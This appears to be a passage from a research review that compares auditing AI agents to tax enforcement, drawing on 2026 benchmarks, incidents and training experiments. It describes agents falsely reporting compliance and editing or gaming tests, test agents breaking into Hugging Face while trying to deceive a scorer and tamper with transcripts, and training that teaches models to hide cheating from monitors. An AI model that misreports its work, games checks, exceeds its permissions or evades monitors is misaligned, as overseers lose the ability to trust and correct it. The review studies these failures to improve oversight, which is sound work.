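Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, also examined what agents reported. They built seven fictional organizations with staff directories, internal documents and work tools, and wrote 97 scenarios in which a user hands over a task and leaves. The agent can't finish the task without breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacks a second signature. The people who could approve an exception are away, so an agent that follows the rule has to stop early and report back.

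The researchers tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. In half of the runs with a rule, they pressed the agent to finish by telling it to see the task through and sending up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early.

| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

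The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. When agents under pressure violated a rule stated in the document, they had opened the relevant passage before first using a work tool in 98 percent of cases. Moving the rule from the document into the instruction reduced violations far more than removing the pressure did, and an overseer can move the rule without any audits.

An AI judge classified the final reports from 178 violations. In each case, the same model had followed the same rule when nobody pressed it to finish.

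| Final report | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed that the agent had complied | 60 | 34% |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 | 24% |
| Disclosed the violation without justifying it | 24 | 13% |
| Left the violation out | 2 | 1% |

Some of the false claims were blatant. One agent sent an unapproved public notice to 6,412 email subscribers, then reported it as a draft awaiting sign-off. The reports in the second row are harder to classify. In one, the agent had released a payment with one signature missing and wrote that it had used a particular payment method "as per the documentation". A reader who knew the procedure and looked up the payment could discover the violation, but most readers would probably see nothing wrong.

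The six models that most often broke rules disclosed only 20 percent of their violations in this sample, while the other six disclosed 73 percent. Comparing models by their own reports can therefore badly mislead an overseer. Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke 90 percent of the document rules and DeepSeek V4 Pro broke 14 percent. In the judged sample, gpt-oss-120b disclosed 3 of its 20 violations and DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed 8 of its 13. If those shares held for all their violations, the overseer would read about a violation in 13 percent of gpt-oss-120b's runs and 9 percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, even though gpt-oss-120b breaks the rules about six times as often.

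Lee and colleagues could see the difference because they counted violations using the tools' logs and the final state of the data, both kept on a separate server, and ignored the reports. The study included no leading commercial models, and its agents received no reward for finishing. If scores contributed to the violations, they did so earlier, during the models' training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

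In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organization METR investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

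Roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in the test were impossible to solve in the required way. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they wrote in their reasoning that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify such answers, though this reasoning may not be what drove their behavior. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

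The attack grew out of that search. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

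The agents overestimated the chance of an audit, as firms in Uruguay did. The firms paid more tax, but the agents put their effort into concealment. At least 20 percent of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. About 7 percent falsified some entries, though the falsifications METR found were only small tests.

The expected penalty may help explain why the agents kept trying. Disqualified agents would have lost only the points for the task, so in the running example *F* would be zero. Hiding then scores at least as well as disclosure at any detection probability, and an agent with an impossible task had no honest way to earn the points. Some agents that thought they had already disqualified themselves volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."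 A maximum penalty for every offence would create the same problem, because an agent that had committed one offence would have nothing more to lose by committing another.

METR found very little reasoning about how to hide from people rather than from automated checks. But no agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. Some of them reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. An overseer could address both problems by giving agents a reporting channel and telling them to use it.

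### The records behind the investigation

METR relied mainly on two records, a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the transcripts contained a little over 90 percent of that activity.

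OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6 when it rebuilt the service that held it. Some agents also communicated elsewhere. By the time OpenAI copied the main board, agents had administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the board but can't rule it out. Thorough tampering with a transcript might also leave no trace in it.

Reading complete records can be expensive. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of AI processing in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had given malicious material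 a deceptively harmless description. METR found no deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

### The developer as a second self-reporter

People outside an AI company depend on the company's account of its agents, much as the company depends on the agents' accounts of themselves. The company has its own reasons to understate problems, because admitting them can drive away customers and invite lawsuits or regulation, and a detailed admission can help competitors. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) study recent AI incidents from the perspective of criminology. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but Lemieux and Abouzeid read the law's definition as excluding nearly all the incidents they examined.

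Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first to disclose it, announcing on July 16 that an unidentified AI model had broken in. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed this the next day. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people thought one or two agents were responsible until METR published its findings. OpenAI may not have known how many agents were involved either, since it was still investigating at the time.

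OpenAI also influenced what METR could examine and publish. It set the dates that the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to its own systems. For METR's first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided nearly all the transcripts of agents that had used the board. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Unlike a tax examiner, METR needed an invitation to investigate. It acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its wording decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

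Anthropic's disclosures illustrate how a first account can be too favorable without being dishonest. In July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which its models had reached real systems during security tests. It described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards the simulation explanation.

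Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend, partly because monitoring would probably catch or limit the harm. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

In October, METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. However, they were not confident that Anthropic's methods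 would have detected a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reading the internal report was therefore useful, but Jurkovic and colleagues were like a tax examiner who reads a more detailed return without seeing the taxpayer's books. Such an examiner can notice a weak argument or a damaging admission but is unlikely to find anything the return leaves out.

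METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public could not check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings, so readers know that important evidence is missing.

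### Whether deterrence applies to AI agents

Lemieux and Abouzeid raise an objection to any comparison with tax enforcement. They coded 18 incidents from 2026 and asked which theories of crime fit them. Classical deterrence requires an offender who anticipates punishment, and they conclude that it "has no referent in the record". An agent that breaks into a company pays no fine and serves no sentence, while the developer and the victim bear the costs. If agents don't anticipate penalties, the deterrence condition might describe a calculation that no agent makes.

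The July attack is a partial counterexample, since the agents expected disqualification and changed their behavior in response. Lemieux and Abouzeid also mention a test in which a Claude model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. They consider such evidence ambiguous. Neither case shows an agent giving up a harmful act for fear of a penalty.

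Even if the purchasing agent has no idea that audits exist, training with a 6-point penalty favors hiding when the detection probability is below 40 percent and disclosure when it is above. A taxpayer who calculates the odds has the same threshold, but here it comes from the training procedure, which responds to the average score.

An incident during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example of this. The model wrote summaries of its work so that it could continue later, and some contained instructions to conceal mistakes. In one, it proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked". The model often followed these instructions. OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. A monitor that covered 20 percent of the samples caught the problem six weeks later, and by then training may have reinforced the behavior many times.

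Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that penalties in training change conduct, but warn that the change may be in the wrong direction. They cite experiments in which models penalized for misconduct visible in their reasoning learned to hide their intentions and continued the misconduct. They compare this to criminals who respond to policing by changing how they offend. Some tax evaders respond similarly to audits by moving their evasion to an unchecked item.

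The objection is stronger for agents that have finished training and are not retrained after an audit. A warning about audits can influence such an agent only if the agent responds to the warning's text, which experiments can test by varying the warning.

### Missing rates and undiscovered harms

None of this evidence shows how often agents hide harm in ordinary work. The benchmarks have a known number of runs, but their designers built every scenario around a conflict between a goal and a rule. Li and colleagues state that their results cannot be used to estimate incident rates for agents in use. If such conflicts arose in one task in 1,000, a model that broke the rule in 40 percent of them would break it in one task in 2,500.

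For real incidents, the number of runs is usually unknown. Lemieux and Abouzeid could include only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, and they had no comparison group of agents that behaved well under similar pressure. They identify one exception, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8 percent). But the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. One model took 17 of the 19 actions, so the rate also depends heavily on which models the institute tested.

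Further searches have kept finding more incidents. Besides Anthropic's fourth incident, the research laboratory Transluce found signs in public records that agents had been probing outside websites as early as March 2026, two months before the earliest previously known activity. An increase in reported incidents could therefore mean that agents are behaving worse or that more people are looking. To estimate the total, researchers would need to know what share of incidents these searches detect. A company can measure this share for its own auditors by planting harms and counting how many they find.

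The harms that come to light are probably also unrepresentative. Hugging Face had security staff and detailed logs, so it could notice and reconstruct an intrusion. A small supplier that loses an order because a purchasing agent falsified a delivery date may never learn that an AI agent was involved.

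## Laboratory experiments with people and AI agents

Unlike the incidents and benchmarks described so far, laboratory experiments can show whether audits change what agents do, because researchers set the audit probability and the penalty. Economists have run such experiments with people since 1978. People in these experiments lose real money when an audit catches them, whereas the AI agents in the 2026 experiments only read about audits.

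### Tax games played for money

In the first tax game, Friedland, Maital and Rutenberg gave 15 Israeli psychology students salary slips and asked them to report their income. The researchers taxed the reported income, audited some reports at random and fined the evaders. Each student tried to finish a round of ten "months" with as much money as possible. An audit in a tax game normally uncovers everything a player has hidden, so the detection rate is 100 percent and *p* equals the audit probability.

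Alm and Malézieux (2020), in *40 Years of Tax Evasion Games*, pooled individual data from 70 papers, with 16,467 players and 256,801 observations. Higher audit probabilities and higher fines both made players more likely to declare everything, and each worked better when the other was high. But among players who still evaded, a higher fine was less effective at getting them to declare more when the audit probability was higher.

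That second result may partly reflect who still evades. Suppose five players hide 20 percent of their income and five hide 80 percent. If a higher fine persuades the first five to declare everything, the average share hidden by evaders rises from 50 to 80 percent, although nobody hides more. An overseer who tracks only the average size of discovered harms could wrongly conclude that such a penalty had failed.

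Higher tax rates reduced compliance in the pooled data, contrary to Yitzhaki's prediction. Results from individual games often differ from the pooled results. In an earlier count by Malézieux, a higher audit probability raised compliance in about 80 percent of games, and a higher fine raised it in 70 percent.

The wording of the instructions can also have a large effect on compliance. Alm and Malézieux describe an experiment by Cadsby, Maynes and Trivedi in which compliance was about 50 percent when the instructions invited players to declare any amount they wanted, and almost 100 percent when the instructions directed them to declare their income. It is unclear how general this effect is, because the abstract of the meta-analysis lists the way players are directed to report among the features that matter, but its introduction reports no effect.

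People also react to uncertainty about how an audit works. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, paid participants more for reporting a higher number from a private random draw, with some risk of a check and a large penalty for lying. When the rules of the check were clear, participants lied about as much whether a person or a machine checked. When the rules were unclear, they overstated their numbers more when a machine checked. Fewer people exaggerated a little, and more either told the truth or claimed the maximum. Keeping an audit formula secret, as the IRS does, may therefore increase misreporting when software does the auditing.

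Some tax games have found that players evade more right after an audit. Firms in Uruguay did not show this "bomb-crater effect". The title of a 2007 study by Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger, which Alm and Malézieux cite, names two possible explanations, misperception of chance and loss repair. If a computer audits each report with a probability of 20 percent, an audit in one round does not change the probability in the next. A player who thinks another audit is unlikely so soon misperceives chance, while a player who evades more to win back a fine is repairing a loss. Loss repair can explain the increase in evasion only among players who paid a fine, but misperception could also affect players who had been honest. Neither explanation requires players to conclude that examiners are bad at detecting evasion, as a plumber might after an audit that missed his cash.

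### A small fine that reduces compliance

Okamoto and colleagues tested how AI agents respond to a stated fine. Each of 12 models played an office purchasing assistant that had to recommend one of five printer toner suppliers. The two suppliers with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week to deliver. The other three charged $2,800 to $3,100, delivered within three days and had better reviews.

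The instructions presented the regulation as an order to use certified suppliers, a neutral statement that a regulation existed, or a rule that was not mandatory. They also either did not mention enforcement or described one of three levels: an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine, a "possible" audit with a $4,800 fine, or a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine. The researchers ran each combination of wording and enforcement 25 times per model.

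Across the combinations, the models chose a certified supplier in 43.5 to 89.5 percent of runs. These rates understate how often the models obeyed, because a third of the combinations explicitly allowed any supplier. When the instructions gave a direct order and did not mention enforcement, 10 of the 12 models complied every time, and the other two did so in 96 and 83 percent of runs.

Mentioning the small fine made many models less compliant. The table shows five of them.

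| Model | Order, no fine mentioned | Order, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |

Okamoto and colleagues write that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models, but their figures for the direct order do not support this. Five of the 12 models still complied every time when the fine was small, and compliance fell by more than 20 percentage points in only three.

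Deterrence theory explains only part of the pattern. The researchers treat "unlikely" as a probability of roughly 20 percent, so the small fine costs the company an average of $480, while the cheapest certified supplier costs $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. An agent that minimized expected cost would break the rule whether the instructions mentioned the small fine or no fine at all, but the agents complied most when no fine was mentioned. The large fine costs $5,760 on average, more than the company would save by breaking the rule, and it brought Gemini's compliance back to 100 percent under the direct order.

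Okamoto and colleagues explain the drop with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for permission to be late. If agents do the same, commercial words should reduce compliance further. With the middle fine and neutral wording, Gemini complied in 64 percent of runs when the text used the word "fine" and in 28 percent when it used "charge", but in 60 percent when it used "surcharge", which is just as commercial. With only 25 runs, a rate near 50 percent could also be off by almost 20 points in either direction.

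The word "unlikely" may also explain the result. An agent that reads only the order may assume normal enforcement, whereas one that reads the small-fine version learns that enforcement is weak. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the fine and the chance of an audit always rose together. A version that stated the $2,400 fine but not the chance of an audit would help separate them. Firms in Uruguay responded differently from these agents. They paid more tax after receiving a letter from which they seem to have learned that audits were rarer than they had thought.

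The drop is consistent with the tax games, where players normally face a fine from the start and researchers compare larger fines with smaller ones. Larger fines also raised Gemini's compliance under the neutral wording, from 10 percent with the small fine to 66 percent with the middle one and 86 percent with the large one. Compliance fell between no stated fine and a small one, a comparison the usual tax game does not include. For models with this weakness, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty figures out of the instructions.

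The researchers also report that, with the neutral wording and the small fine, compliance fell to 9 percent or less in all 12 models when an employee's message said the toner had to arrive quickly. But the message also said that both certified suppliers were too slow, so no supplier was both fast enough and allowed under the rule. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent recommended no supplier, so an agent that refused to choose could not improve the compliance rate. The result is therefore better evidence of how agents handle tasks with no acceptable honest solution than of how they respond to time pressure.

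### A notice of human review

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents tasks they could not complete honestly. Each of the 20 small programming tasks came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a function had to convert temperatures correctly, but one test required 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed. An honest agent therefore had to leave one test failing. An agent cheated if it edited the test file or wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

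Half of the runs included a notice that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The planned experiment had 600 runs with five models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs. The table shows the other three models, followed by two that the researchers added later.

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
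|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% | 84% |

GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of runs, Qwen in 69 percent and DeepSeek in 65 percent, counting runs with and without the notice together. Across the five planned models, the notice reduced the odds of cheating by an estimated 40 percent, but the effect was not statistically significant, even before correcting for testing several hypotheses. The effect also differed greatly between models. With the notice, Kimi's cheating runs fell from 57 to 26 out of 60, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance, while DeepSeek and Qwen barely changed.

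DeepSeek and Qwen had registered the notice. The share of their cheating runs in which the agent considered detection in its reasoning rose from 18 to 53 percent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 percent for Qwen. One Qwen agent edited the test file and reasoned that an auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary".

The notice also promised a review but stated no penalty. As in the attack on Hugging Face, agents may therefore have had little to lose by hiding what they did. Telling them about a penalty might help, but Okamoto and colleagues' results suggest that a small one could backfire.

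A short instruction worked far better than the notice. It told the agent that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that leaving the test failing and explaining the conflict was "an acceptable outcome" and what the agent should do. None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs with this instruction, and the agents reported the conflict in all but one run. In the matching runs without it, the five models that cheated did so 88 percent of the time.

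The instruction specified which requirement mattered more and also told agents that they could safely report the problem. The experiment doesn't show which part stopped the cheating. It also doesn't show that clear instructions can replace audits, because the researchers knew exactly which conflict the agents would meet. But it suggests that much of the original cheating came from an unclear instruction, and that an overseer who finds such a conflict can fix it with less effort than auditing every run would take.

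Asking models what they would do is a poor substitute for testing them. GPT-5.6 chose the honest option in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's hypothetical dilemmas, including some about similar shortcuts, such as marking a failing test as skipped.

### Open and hidden violations

The purchasing agents broke the rule openly far more often than the coding agents did. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 recommendations of an uncertified supplier and found that 96 percent mentioned the rule or its enforcement. This figure includes many conversations in which an employee had already mentioned the certificate, the regulation or the audits. In the runs without such pressure from an employee, 7 to 27 percent of violations, depending on the model, did not mention the rule. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest overall shares of violations that did not mention the rule, although they were among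 the four most compliant models.

In the planned coding experiment, agents clearly explained the conflict in their final reports in only 72 of 264 cheating runs (27 percent). Many other reports contained a hint that few readers would understand. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent wrote code that returned the wrong temperature and reported that it preserved the tests' "explicit 100°C calibration expectation". The agents rarely cheated by mistake, since they recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 97 percent of cheating runs, including those of the two added models.

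The difference may arise partly because disclosure is riskier for a coding agent than for a purchasing assistant. A purchasing assistant that recommends a cheap supplier can mention the rule and still satisfy the employee who asked for a good price, but a coding agent that admits it broke the specification risks having its work rejected. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models.

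Cheating and concealment also vary separately. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus both cheated in 83 of 120 runs, but Kimi clearly explained the conflict in 70 of them and Qwen in 30. An overseer could discover most of Kimi's violations by reading its reports. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict, so the overseer would have to check the code.

### What agents pick up from other agents

News of someone else's punishment had one of the largest effects in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment. They added a note to some requests that an audit had caught another office of the company, which had paid the full fine. With the neutral wording and the small fine, the note raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 percent and Gemini's from 12 to 80 percent. The note, as printed, gave the fine as $4,800, twice the figure in the rule, and added that the legal department wanted people to keep it in mind.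 Some of the effect may come from the larger fine or the legal department's advice. A note that the other office had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams of three and added to each team a fourth member whose messages the researchers had written. The agents shared a chat and faced impossible coding tasks like those in the earlier experiment. In some teams, the fourth member announced that it had cheated and that everyone did. In others, it said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, or it said nothing.

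The agents cheated in 66.2 percent of runs after the dishonest message, 55.7 percent after the honest one and 62.9 percent after no message. The averages changed little because the two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 and Gemini nearly always did. DeepSeek's rate changed much more, from 78 percent after no message to 98 percent after the dishonest message and 45 percent after the honest one. Among the other models, the dishonest message produced a net increase of only two cheating agents compared with no message, out of 360 in each group.

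Timing partly explains why the messages had little effect on the models. In 86 percent of GPT-5.6's runs, the agent had written code to pass the faulty test before the fourth member posted anything, so the message came too late to influence that decision.

Agents also adopted the dishonest member's excuse. Among agents that cheated after the dishonest message, 13.7 percent described cheating as normal practice, compared with 3.4 percent of those that cheated after silence. Some called it "the team norm", although they had heard from only one teammate. An overseer who reads such an excuse in several reports should not assume that the agents came up with it independently.

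The researchers told half of the teams that a human auditor would review the chat. All the agents had instructions not to discuss their tasks, but 6.3 percent of those in monitored teams did, compared with 3.2 percent of the others. Ozer and colleagues suggest that agents saw the auditor as someone they could report to, since most of the forbidden posts pointed out the faulty test. Only 60 agents posted anything, so this explanation is tentative. Monitoring did not reliably make agents more likely to report the dishonest member's cheating to the user. The two Claude models reported it in 87 to 97 percent of runs, whether or not the chat was monitored, and the other models in at most 20 percent.

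Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads through a shared record of teammates' work. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and also used programming tasks with a faulty test. An automatic label marked each piece of code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise, so honest code was always marked as rejected.

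| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted, and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| A teammate's cheat, unlabelled, and an honest teammate's warning | 20% |

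The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat. Rejecting a cheat seems to remove the apparent permission but leave the method visible. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

News of a penalty was much less effective here than it was on Grok. One likely reason is that a purchasing agent deterred by the news could choose a certified supplier and still complete its task, whereas these coding agents had no honest way to get their work accepted. The difference between the models could also explain the result.

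Agents can start cheating without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. Agents could learn from this sentence how limited the checking was, as they could from the word "unlikely" in the purchasing experiment. An overseer who describes an audit in detail may also reveal what it doesn't check.

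In networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbors, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This comparison exaggerates the neighbors' effect if agents were more likely to cheat on some problems regardless of what their neighbors did. On one of the two problems, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. On the other, the share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12 percent after three rounds. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

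### Announced and experienced audits

Players in a tax game know the audit probability, go through audits and lose money. Each AI experiment included only part of this. The purchasing and coding agents read about audits that never took place, and Vaid's agents could see the results of checks on their teammates. Nobody audited an agent, told it the result and then measured what it did on a long series of later tasks, so it is unknown whether agents show a bomb-crater effect. Researchers could test for one by auditing agents at random during a long conversation and reminding them that the audit probability had not changed.

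The closest evidence comes from Vaid's test of whether cheating carried over to a new problem. When the second problem followed in the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it in 70 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39 and 32 percent.

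Even when earlier events remain visible, models may not learn from them as people do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a game in which each player chose how much to pay into a shared fund. People typically contribute less as the rounds go on and they see others holding back. The models' average contributions stayed flat or rose, and did not drop in the final round, even though the instructions had announced it. This result may not apply to current agents, because the models were older and had at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger study by Affonso, cited by Teo, found that models did stop cooperating in the last round.

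Average responses are also less useful for models than for people. A tax authority deals with many different people, so the average response to a fine is useful even if individuals vary. A company may use a thousand copies of one model, so it needs to know how that model responds. For example, the small fine reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100 to 34 percent, and a company using only that model would gain little from knowing the average response of 12 models.

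### Prompts and trained incentives

These experiments are most useful to an overseer who can change an agent's instructions but not retrain it, because they test the exact changes the overseer might make, such as adding a notice of review or removing any mention of a fine's size. The overseer should test the effect again for each new model, since the same words made some models more honest and had no effect on others.

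These experiments reveal much less about what audits would do in training. In Okamoto and colleagues' scenario, the purchasing agent's company would have paid the fine, and the agent's score did not depend on whether anyone collected it. The experiment therefore measured how an agent weighs its employer's money against following a rule. A model that ignores a notice of review might still become more honest if training penalized it for what the reviews found.

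The opposite can also happen. Suppose the purchasing agent sees a notice in every training run that an auditor will check its report, but audits find only 3 percent of hidden shortcuts and the penalty is 6 points. Hiding then averages 13.7 points and disclosure scores 10, so training favors hiding despite the notice. If the overseer instead audits every run with the notice and no others, and finds every hidden shortcut in the audited runs, hiding averages 4 points with the notice and 14 without it. The agent could learn to disclose shortcuts only when it sees the notice. An experiment comparing its behavior with and without the notice would show that the notice was very effective, although training had taught the agent to hide shortcuts whenever the notice was missing.

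## Training experiments on penalties and disclosure

In most of the laboratory experiments on AI agents, the penalty was only a sentence in the instructions. A penalty applied during training changes the model. It can stop the harmful behavior, but it can also teach the model to hide it, so researchers have also tried rewarding honest disclosure.

### What a penalty discourages

In reinforcement learning, a low score makes the agent less likely to repeat anything it did in that attempt. When a check catches a shortcut, the penalty therefore discourages both the shortcut and whatever revealed it. The agent can raise its score by dropping either one.

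A small calculation shows how this can reinforce hiding. At first, the purchasing agent takes no shortcut on 50 percent of its orders and scores 10 on each. On 40 percent, it takes a shortcut that leaves an obvious trace. The overseer always finds this shortcut and applies a 6-point penalty, so the agent scores 4. On the other 10 percent, the agent takes a shortcut that leaves no trace and scores 14, because the overseer never finds it. In each round of training, the share of each behaviour is multiplied by its score divided by the average score.

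| Rounds of training | No shortcut | Shortcut with a trace | Shortcut without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 5 | 48% | 0.4% | 52% |
| 10 | 15% | 0% | 85% |

The penalty at first reduces the total share of orders with shortcuts, from 50 to 34 percent in two rounds. After ten rounds the overseer finds no shortcuts, but the agent takes one on 85 percent of orders. If the overseer had caught more than 40 percent of the traceless shortcuts, those shortcuts would have scored below 10 on average and become less common relative to honest orders.

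### Penalties of different sizes

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, varied the size of the penalty while training a small coding model, Qwen3-8B. The model could edit both its program and the tests that checked it, and was instructed to pass the tests "by any means necessary". Passing earned 1 point. A detector that read the model's internal states gave each attempt a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the researchers deducted this score multiplied by a weight.

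| Weight of the penalty | Share of passing attempts that cheated | Honest passes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10 |
| 1 | 30% | 23 |
| 10 | 3% | 27 |

The deterrence condition explains most of this. At a weight of 0.5, a cheat detected with certainty still earns half a point, whereas an honest program that fails the tests earns nothing. A weight of 1 only takes back the gain, so *F* is zero. In a similar series of runs, a weight of 2 was enough to reduce cheating to about 2 percent. With the large penalties, honest programs that also passed a hidden set of tests made up 16 to 17 percent of attempts, compared with 3 to 6 percent without a penalty.

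Detection was almost certain in these runs, so they don't test whether huge penalties can make up for rare audits. In one case, however, detection failed. The researchers based the penalty on a detector that looked only at the words in the files. At first, it rated a cheating program as more suspicious than an honest one 96 percent of the time. By step 240 of training, that figure had fallen to 14 percent, and 46 percent of passing attempts cheated. The penalty weight was 10 throughout, but a large penalty has no effect once the detector stops identifying the offence.

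Detectors can also learn the wrong target. Jiang and colleagues trained seven detectors only on examples of successful cheating, then tested them on all attempts to cheat, most of which had failed. On problems where the model could edit the tests, six of the seven usually rated an attempt to cheat as less suspicious than honest work on the same problem. An overseer who trains a detector only on harmful acts that succeeded may leave failed attempts unpunished.

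### Penalties on stated intentions

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. The best-known warning about penalizing this reasoning comes from Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor read its reasoning for signs of cheating. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning. Similarly, if a tax authority fined plumbers for writing down their undeclared cash jobs, some might declare the cash, but others would stop keeping records.

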